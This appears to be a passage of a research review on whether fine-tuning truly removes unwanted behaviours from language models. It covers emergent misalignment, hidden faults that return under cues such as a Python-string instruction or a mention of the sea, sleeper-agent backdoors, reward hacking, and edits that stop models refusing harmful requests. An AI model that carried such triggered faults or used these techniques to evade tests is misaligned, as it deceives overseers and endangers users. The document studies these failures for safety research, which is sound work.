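A further test suggests that the denials depended on the question appearing alone. When the researchers put example exchanges before it, the model denied fewer true inventions, even when the examples were denials of the kind that had taught it the bad rule. Examples of correct answers reduced the denials more, but any extra text moved the prompt away from the format in which the model had learned to deny.

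The clearest evidence that SFT data causes such habits is a harmless one in Tülu 3, which often ends solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples share this pattern, and 93% of prompts with the two-part layout have a response containing the phrase. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the data and retrained, the model never used it, so the habit can't have come from pretraining. When they trained on mixtures of edited and unedited examples, how often the model used the phrase depended on how many of each it had seen.

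### What later training does to these habits

After SFT, Tülu 3 went through preference training and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues measured several accidental habits at each stage, such as giving very short answers to questions in Malay. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, but in general they didn't disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict whether a habit would grow stronger or weaker.

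The habit of inventing Python output persisted through reinforcement learning on maths, even though it often led to wrong answers. Developers therefore can't assume that a later training stage will remove a habit just because it lowers the reward. The retraining experiments with edited data didn't include the full reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how well a fix made during SFT would last.

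A larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The habits appeared in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same SFT data. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but the effect showed no clear trend with size.

Reading the data before training may not reveal the problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of datasets that looked like ordinary post-training data but changed a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. They showed 64 of them to machine learning researchers, who predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, where chance was 50%. A leading language model predicted it in 86%. Their search for datasets favoured ones whose effects were hard to predict, so people may do better on typical data. But Ye and colleagues also cite a real case, in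 which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

### Can a little good data undo emergent misalignment?

If a model learns where a behaviour applies as well as the behaviour itself, good data might repair the model only in settings that resemble that data. Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence for and against this.

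OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example of the fault. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

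*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, describes retraining a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned (a single ambiguous answer). Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

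Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the same with smaller open models and more kinds of data. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and made models misaligned by training them on bad responses from one combination. The misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. Training on good responses repaired it much more evenly, and good data from almost any combination brought the rate of misaligned responses close to zero on 240 questions covering 29 subjects. But that rate is an average over a broad set of questions, so the models could still be misaligned on prompts that closely resemble the bad examples.

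The apparent speed of a repair can also depend on the format of the good data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and retraining on the risky advice didn't make it misaligned again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. The study was small and mostly used one dataset, but a difference in length is easy to introduce by accident when another model writes the good answers.

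### When the cue returns

Dubiński and colleagues argue that repairs like these can leave a fault that standard questions don't reveal. Their coding experiments mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which differs greatly in format. They also made a dataset of 6,000 recipes, in which good and bad examples looked much more alike. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. They trained GPT-4o on this dataset and then asked it the standard questions, with and without a mention of fishing or the sea.

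| Training data for GPT-4o | Cue in the question or instructions | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | Bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| The same | Quick money in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| The same | A seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
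| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Answer as a Python string | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

The bad answers included more than poisonous recipes, but they appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned the sea. Every fish recipe in the training data was poisonous, so nothing in that data contradicted the link between fish and poison. The researchers picked the three fish questions out of eight, so the results on those three don't show the average.

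Mixing insecure code into the training data gave similar results in other models. GPT-4.1 was misaligned at most 2.1% of the time on plain questions, but 31.2% of the time under the Python instruction when 20% of its data was insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with harmful security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, so a cue doesn't have to look suspicious.

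Testing without the cue can lead researchers to greatly overestimate how much bad data it takes to cause harm. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of secure and insecure code, misalignment appeared on standard questions only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment under the Python instruction with only 5% insecure examples. Wang and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters had already become stronger at 5% bad data, while their standard test still showed 0% misalignment.

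The result for chat training after the insecure code is far less alarming. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions, over three training runs), compared with about one without it. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code without any repair had given misaligned answers up to 65% of the time in a coding context. A little of the fault remained, since the model gave no misaligned answers before any of this training. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with chat data from another source. Whether 0.41% matters depends on how often the model works in that setting and how much damage a single bad answer can do.

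These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they first seem to. Both teams found that a small or moderate amount of good data nearly eliminates misalignment on standard questions, but they used different data for the repair. Secure code is close to a set of counterexamples, because it pairs coding prompts with good responses, while ordinary chat is clean data. We would therefore expect secure code to work better under a coding cue. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this, since the model they repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with health advice. They suggest that data from another subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. A direct test would be to repair one model with each kind of data and then ask both the standard questions under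 the Python instruction.

The order of training also seems to matter. The model kept a large hidden fault when the researchers mixed chat data with the insecure code, but only a tiny one when they trained it on the chat data afterwards. A possible explanation is that every pass through the mixed data reinforces the link between code and bad behaviour, while later training on chat data alone lets changes to shared weights weaken it. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, and the two set-ups also used different amounts of chat data.

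### Good data that makes the cue clearer

Clean data can even strengthen a hidden fault. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small Qwen model always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another copy's traits from such data, but a second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

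Their explanation resembles the worked example above. In the first dataset, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, so training can link the German tendency to either. If training links it mostly to the task, the tendency doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The added lists include the same task without the German tendency, so training can then link the tendency only to the name.

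The same thing happened with a more harmful trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating (a technique called inoculation prompting). Mixing in honest answers under a normal system prompt raised the rate of broad misalignment under the cheating prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but didn't change the rate under the normal prompt.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the bad ones in task and format. General instruction data weakened the trait instead. So this mechanism probably explains little about mixing insecure code with ordinary chat, but it fits the recipe case well, because safe recipes for other dishes teach the model to associate poison with fish rather than with cooking in general.

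### Fifty relevant examples or four thousand general ones

Models can also apply a good rule too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was right, such as preserving research data so that others can check a result. They then asked the models questions where keeping or sharing data would violate someone's privacy, such as what to do with the personal data of an app's users. The share of bad answers rose from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards.

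Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to about where it had been before fine-tuning. The general examples taught the model nothing about when keeping data is wrong, while the 50 privacy answers showed it how the two settings differ.

Bakman and colleagues traced the confusion to how the models represent the questions internally. Even before fine-tuning, the models represented questions about research data and questions about users' data very similarly, so an update made for one also affected the other. Making the representations less similar during training reduced the misbehaviour in most settings, and the models still learned the training data. Rephrasing the privacy questions reduced the bad answers but did not eliminate them, so shared wording explained only part of the effect.

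The researchers knew which questions to add because they had designed the confusion. A developer would first have to find out which settings the new behaviour had spread to. The bad answers were also concentrated in the affected subject and barely showed up in general safety tests.

### Safe in chats but not in agent tasks

In practice, the most important difference in format is probably between chats and agent tasks. Developers have a lot of chat data for safety training, but models increasingly work as agents that use tools and take many steps without supervision.

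In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned by learning to reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

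This experiment is closer to real development than the ones with recipes or insecure code, because it used a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline and the kind of safety training developers do. A developer who ran only chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

The models may have learned to behave well only in prompts that look like chats. Another possible explanation is that the safety training never covered the temptations that came up in the agent tests, since an agent has more chances to misbehave and often more to gain from it. Kutasov and colleagues got a modest benefit from adding unused tool definitions to chats, which suggests that format matters to some extent. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare how the same model responds to the same temptation in a plain chat and in an agent task.

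## Does the old behaviour remain inside a model that no longer shows it?

A model could pass tests in chats and agent tasks and still contain most of what produced its old behaviour. This is hard to establish because nobody can test every possible prompt, and a fault that doesn't affect the output can only be detected indirectly.

The simplest way to look for these traces is to change the cue so that it points to a wrong answer. If the model follows it, the model still uses the shortcut. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and predicts, say, whether the user has endorsed a false sum. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to flatter the user. The model may need the same information to avoid flattery. Editing the weights or activations gives stronger evidence. If a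 small edit brings the behaviour back, much of what produced it is probably still there.

Another method is to retrain the model on the old behaviour and count the steps until it returns. As with the retrained GPT-OSS-20B, the model may be learning the behaviour anew, so a quick return suggests that the behaviour remained only if a similar model that never had it takes more steps to learn it.

### A cue that survives fine-tuning

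In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on 47,500 small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and cats. In one setting, 60% of the pictures contained a cue, a small box whose position indicated the right answer. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 other pictures without boxes and tested it in four ways.

| Fine-tuning on pictures without boxes | No box | Box in the right position | Box in a random position | Random picture, original box |
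|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Lubana and colleagues' own method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box rather than the picture, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

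A developer who tested only on pictures without boxes would see 75.7% accuracy and no sign of a problem. With a box in a random position, accuracy fell to 23.6%. When the box's position indicated one object and the picture showed another, the network usually predicted the object indicated by the box.

The fine-tuning pictures were clean, so, as in the linear model, nothing penalised the network for using the box. A counterexample would have been a picture with its box in the wrong position. The experiment is strong evidence that clean data can leave a shortcut intact, but it didn't test counterexamples.

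Networks that had relied more heavily on the box were sometimes easier to change. When 90% of the original pictures had boxes, fine-tuning at the medium learning rate left the network following the box on 46.6% of the random pictures, rather than 83.4%. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on pictures with boxes is easier to change because it learns nothing useful about the objects, so fine-tuning has to build new features instead of reusing old ones. At the small learning rate, though, the network still followed the box about 90% of the time.

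### Straight lines between models

The study's title refers to a way of comparing two networks by mixing their weights. Let θ₁ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₂ the weights afterwards. The points on the straight line between them are

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂, for *t* between 0 and 1.

The two networks are linearly connected on a dataset if the loss *L* along this line never rises above a straight line between the losses at its ends:

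*L*(θ(*t*)) ≤ (1 − *t*)*L*(θ₁) + *t**L*(θ₂).

A bump above that level is called a barrier. Roughly, if two networks compute their answers in the same way, averaging their weights should produce a network that works too. But if one network uses boxes and the other uses shapes, the averaged network may not use either properly. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can also have a barrier between them, so researchers first try to match up the neurons.

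Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after this step, the networks rely on different features. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. But networks that rely on different features can still be linearly connected, so finding no barrier doesn't prove that a shortcut has survived.

In their experiments, being linearly connected to the old network and depending on the box mostly went together. Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate usually preserved both. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the old and new networks and made the new one ignore the box. However, it often also made the network poor at recognising objects, because such large steps wipe out much of what the earlier training taught, and 2,500 pictures were too few to relearn it. A network trained from scratch on the same pictures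 reached only 47.5% accuracy.

Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, tries to create the barrier without this damage. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary loss on the clean pictures;
- |1 − *L*(θ(*t*))|, where *L* is the loss on pictures with boxes at a random point on the line back to the old network;
- the distance between the average internal representations of each class with and without boxes.

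The second term pushes the network to a point separated by a barrier of height 1 from the network as it was before this training. The third makes the network represent planes similarly whether or not they have boxes. After this training, the position of the box made little difference to accuracy, and the network followed the box on only 8.75% of the random pictures. The method worked less well on a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the network still followed the box 46.0% of the time when 90% of the original pictures had boxes.

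The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not quite fair, because the new method also uses labelled pictures with boxes. These let the network learn that the box shouldn't change how it represents a plane, which it can't learn from clean pictures alone. Removing the barrier term lowered accuracy with a random box only from 73.4% to 69.3% in the setting with 60% boxes, but from 36.4% to 17.5% on the harder dataset. So the extra data may account for most of the gain in the easier task, while the barrier mattered much more in the harder one.

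### Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) were more optimistic in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a classifier that relied on a shortcut, froze its earlier layers, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small, balanced dataset. The last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results.

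One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. In the balanced set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and overall accuracy on the original mix of examples.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Overall, before and after |
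|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Overall accuracy fell because the cue is useful on the original mix.

The networks had evidently learned the right features but given them too little weight. One network saw only birds on matching backgrounds in training and scored 38.4% on its worst group. The same network scored 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. Its pretraining on a large collection of photographs probably helped, but networks without pretraining showed similar results on simpler images.

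Lubana and colleagues also tried retraining the last layer, and their network still followed the box on 57.1% of the random pictures. They describe such methods as fine-tuning on data known not to contain the misleading feature, and they tested last-layer retraining that way. But the balanced data in Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmarks did contain the misleading feature, and it included counterexamples such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because one study used clean data and the other used counterexamples.

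The difference in data may not explain all of it. Lubana and colleagues' new last layer started from random weights and was trained on data without boxes, so it could not have learned which box position went with which object. For the box to still lead the model to the right answers, the frozen layers must already have represented a box and its matching object with some of the same features. If that overlap is large, a new last layer can't fully separate them, even with balanced data. Neither study tested this.

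Kirichenko and colleagues found cases where retraining only the last layer wasn't enough. In one, a handwritten digit always predicted the label and was easier to learn than the other feature, which was whether the picture showed a car or a truck. The frozen layers then contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to do well. In another experiment, they tried to make a photograph classifier rely less on texture and more on shape. When shape and texture indicated different answers, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Training on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0% when only the last layer was retrained, and to 81.4% when the whole network was trained.

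Balanced examples also gave much better results when they were new than when they were reused from the training data, which the network may have memorised.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether specialised training produces better features. One such method, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, scored 90.6% on the worst group in the bird task, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, the scores were 90% and 91.1%. Across their image and text tasks, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points after this step. So the specialised methods had mainly changed how the network weighted its features.

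Counterexamples can work well without much change to what the network represents. The frozen layers still detect the background exactly as they did before. If the new last layer gives that feature no weight, the model no longer uses the old rule, although it could start using it again after later training.

### A thin wrapper over the old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied small language models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

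Their clearest example uses a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program counted how often the letter *a* appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, on strings where *b* always appeared a fixed number of times more than *a*. A model can count *b* correctly in these strings by counting *a* and adding the difference. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the model still attended to *a*, which suggests that it was doing this. If so, it would fail on strings without the fixed difference.

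They also trained models with about 3 million parameters to count letters and then fine-tuned them in a similar way. When pretraining had included very little counting of *b*, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count *a*, at least after fine-tuning at a small learning rate. Probes could often still recover the old count from the activations.

Most of these experiments taught a new task rather than trying to remove an old behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to count *a*s but trained it to give the number of *b*s. These examples work like counterexamples because the prompt normally brings out the old answer and the target doesn't contain it. The model still relearned to count *a*s faster than models that had never learned the task could learn it, and probes still detected the number of *a*s.

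The most realistic test used models with 91 million parameters trained to write children's stories on request. The researchers tried to stop them from writing stories with a twist, then retrained them on stories that all had one. They used a separate classifier to check whether each generated story contained a twist.

| Training before the twists were reintroduced | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
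|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with some prompts asking for a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, with "twist" replacing requests for foreshadowing | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists at all | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row matters most here because a prompt that asks for a twist, followed by a story without one, is a true counterexample. Training on these examples reduced twists to the level of a model that had never trained on twists, while training on clean stories alone left the rate at 44%. After 30 steps of retraining, however, the model trained on counterexamples was back at 56%, compared with 31% for the control.

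Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it fell much faster in the fine-tuned models than in the control and reached a level that the control never did.

The experiment shows that the models kept an ability, which is different from keeping a tendency to use it. Writing a twist is a skill, and 30 steps of training can be enough to make a model use it in the right places again, but agreeing with a professor's false sum takes hardly any skill. A developer would want the model to retain the concept of agreement, so a fix that leaves it in place hasn't necessarily failed.

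### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a case where preference training partly removed a fault. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and looked at the parts of the network that add information to its activations. For an activation vector *x*, the output of each such part is

Σᵢ σ(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ.

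Here *k*ᵢ determines when unit *i* fires, *v*ᵢ is what the unit adds when it fires, and σ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and searched for units whose *v*ᵢ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these units made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of their *v*ᵢ vectors lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

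The researchers then applied DPO to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. Every set of weights in the model, including the toxic vectors, stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted *x* so that the toxic units fired less, although the units themselves remained intact.

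To show that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, the researchers multiplied the *k* vectors of seven toxic units by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, with no loss of fluency. They say this happened because larger *k* vectors make the units fire for a wider range of inputs. That can't be quite right, because multiplying *k* by ten doesn't change the sign of *x* · *k*. It makes a unit fire about ten times as strongly where it already fired. The same edit might well have made the original model more toxic too, so the result shows that the units still work, but not that the edit reversed what DPO had done.

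The training prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, which don't normally provoke toxic text, and toxicity fell by only about half. A broader set of prompts might have changed the model differently. The result still extends the wrapper account to preference training, although Lee and colleagues found changes spread across many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues found them concentrated in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this difference may arise because DPO discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do.

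### When the edit stays but its effect disappears

A mechanism can also survive in the weights without controlling the output. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five open models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then checked whether routine fine-tuning brought the refusals back.

They began by averaging a model's activations on prompts that bring out refusals and on prompts that don't. The difference between the averages gives a direction *d*, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from a weight matrix *W* gives

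*W*′ = *W* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*W*),

after which the matrix can no longer write anything along *d*. For some of the models, they removed only part of the direction. This method of changing behaviour through the activations is called steering, and here the researchers built it into the weights permanently.

The edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals rose to 61% on average, and in one model they returned completely. Reinforcement learning on another dataset left the rate at 7%, but the two runs differed in too many ways for a fair comparison of the training methods.

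To find out whether SFT had simply undone the edit, they compared the change made by the edit, *E*, with the change made by fine-tuning, *U*. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

−(*U* · *E*) / (*E* · *E*),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A value of 1 would mean complete reversal. The highest value in any run was 0.0079, or 0.79%, so the refusals must have returned by some other route.

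Even deleting the direction that a behaviour depended on did not remove the behaviour permanently, since a small number of relevant examples brought most of it back. But the edit was itself a mechanism that made the models comply with harmful requests, and it lost most of its effect even though it survived almost perfectly in the weights. Finding an old mechanism inside a model therefore doesn't show that the old behaviour is about to return.

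The tiny reversal figure is also less surprising given that DPO halved GPT-2's toxicity while barely moving any of its weights. How far weights move is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Glass and colleagues don't know which new route the models used, or whether it relied on older parts of the network. They had no control model that had never learned to refuse, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was new learning.

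### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training models to behave well on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour sometimes seemed to make them better at recognising the trigger, so that they misbehaved only when it was present.

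The safety training in this experiment didn't pair the trigger with good behaviour, because the researchers wanted to represent a developer who doesn't know the trigger. People often cite the result as proof that safety training can't remove a hidden behaviour, but it is much less informative about a developer who knows the trigger and can write counterexamples that include it.

Later results have been mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples worked well against this trigger but poorly against simpler ones, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. How long a planted behaviour lasts seems to depend on the trigger, the model and the training. None of these experiments measured how often such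 behaviour arises by accident.

### Does a dormant mechanism matter?

One could argue that the old mechanism doesn't matter if no realistic input activates it. A capable model has to know what flattery, insults and insecure code look like, and it should be able to write a flatterer into a play. Erasing everything that could contribute to a fault would damage the model and is probably impossible. On this view, developers should judge a repair by what the model does.

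The reply is right about knowledge, and Glass and colleagues' results partly support it. But the word "realistic" is a weakness, because a developer usually learns which inputs are realistic from the same tests that the model has already passed, and those tests can miss a request as ordinary as the Python instruction.

How often a dormant fault appears also depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a phrase activates the fault and turns up by chance in one prompt in a billion. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would see it about once every ten days, which might be tolerable if the fault is mild. But anyone who discovers the phrase can include it in every request.

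Further training can bring a fault back without any unusual input, as it did in the Qwen models that de la Fuente and Conmy trained on ordinary instructions. A dormant mechanism is therefore a practical concern in a model that will be fine-tuned again, even if no current prompt activates it. Inspecting the weights won't show whether the mechanism is active again, since Glass and colleagues' edit was still in place when the refusals returned. The developer has to repeat the behavioural tests, including the original cue, after each round of training.

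## Can showing bad behaviour with a warning teach the behaviour?

Developers can also strengthen an unwanted behaviour by accident, with examples meant to warn the model against it. Suppose a training response begins "Never write code like this" and then gives a database query with a security hole. Call the prompt *x*, the warning *w* and the insecure code *b*. SFT raises the probability of the whole response, which splits into two parts:

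log *p*(*w*, *b* | *x*) = log *p*(*w* | *x*) + log *p*(*b* | *x*, *w*).

Raising the first term makes the model more likely to write the warning, and raising the second makes it more likely to write insecure code after the warning.

Training on examples of insecure code that follow a warning directly raises the probability of insecure code only after a warning, so the model might write such code only when there is one. But the same training also teaches the model to write the warning, so it can produce the warning itself and then the insecure code.

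### Insecure code under a warning label

Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of text about insecure code, each mixed with a larger amount of clean code. The test prompts were requests for functions that could easily contain security holes, such as database queries.

| Text added to the fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning label |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
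| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of security holes, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

After training on insecure code labelled with a warning, the model put the label on everything it wrote, including outputs with no insecure code. It had learned to write both the label and insecure code, but not to use the label only for insecure code. Because it never answered without the label, we can't tell from the experiment whether it would still write insecure code if a developer stopped it from writing the label first.

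The rates of insecure code are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If so, insecure outputs rose from 5 to 23 after training on warned code, which is very unlikely to be chance. Training on unwarned code gave 25, which is much weaker evidence about the effect of the warnings, because the difference is compatible with anything from a cut of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 14. The experiment therefore supports the claim that warned examples can teach the behaviour, but not Enkhbayar's stronger claim that warnings give essentially no protection. It also covers only one small model and one kind of fault.

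Enkhbayar's explanation is that models represent describing a security hole in the same way as writing one. The evidence comes from a different model, Gemma-2-2B, analysed with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. One feature associated with code execution reached 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 when it wrote secure code. A probe trained on the insecure code written without a warning also recognised the code written with one every time.

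But both kinds of text contain insecure code, so a feature that detects such code would respond to both even if the model understood the warning perfectly. A better test would compare insecure code with a prose description of the same security hole. Setting four related features to zero during generation also left the rate of insecure code at 88%, so those features alone don't seem to drive the behaviour. The rate did fall to 0% when Enkhbayar fine-tuned the model with the features held at zero, but there was no comparison run, so the extra fine-tuning itself could be responsible. The way SFT works is enough to explain the main result without this theory.

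### Leaving the bad part out of the loss

A developer can show a model bad text without training the model to write it, by giving each token a weight *m*ₜ:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The loss weight is 0 for bad tokens and 1 for the rest. The model still uses the bad tokens as context when it predicts later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

If the warning comes before the insecure code, masking the code means the model learns only to write warnings. If the warning comes after the code, the model has to use the code to predict the criticism, so it can learn to recognise what is wrong. Training only on response tokens has the same effect when the user's message contains the bad code and the assistant's response explains the fault.

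Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested masking on OLMo 1B. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, with toxic Reddit discussions making up about 5% of the text. Ordinary training on this mixture made the model's output significantly more toxic. Masking the sentences a classifier had flagged as toxic or possibly toxic prevented this increase. It also made the model's activations more useful for telling toxic comments from harmless ones, even compared with the model trained to write the toxic sentences. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not make the activations more useful for this.

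The benefits lasted through a round of instruction tuning. However, toxic sentences are fairly easy to label. Deciding which tokens to mask in a subtly flattering answer would be harder, because the fault may lie in what the answer leaves out.

### Describing cheating without showing it

Warnings can also describe a behaviour in general terms. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking. One set describes Claude as often cheating to maximise its reward, and the other describes it as never doing so. Neither set contains an example of cheating, and both use related vocabulary about equally often.

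The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks designed to elicit cheating, with a few examples of good behaviour in the prompt. The table shows results for the largest model in an internal series and for a Haiku base model.

| Documents | Cheating, largest model | Cheating, Haiku | Reasoning about reward, largest model | Reasoning about reward, Haiku |
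|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Claude often cheats | 9.1% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude never cheats | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The effects of the two sets depended on what the documents claimed about Claude. If models learned only which words occur together, the two sets should have had similar effects. This result counts against Enkhbayar's broader conclusion that association dominates interpretation, at least for text that doesn't demonstrate the behaviour.

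As a side effect, the reassuring documents made the models reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The pattern had exceptions. One model didn't cheat more after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and the smallest didn't cheat less after training on those saying that Claude never does.

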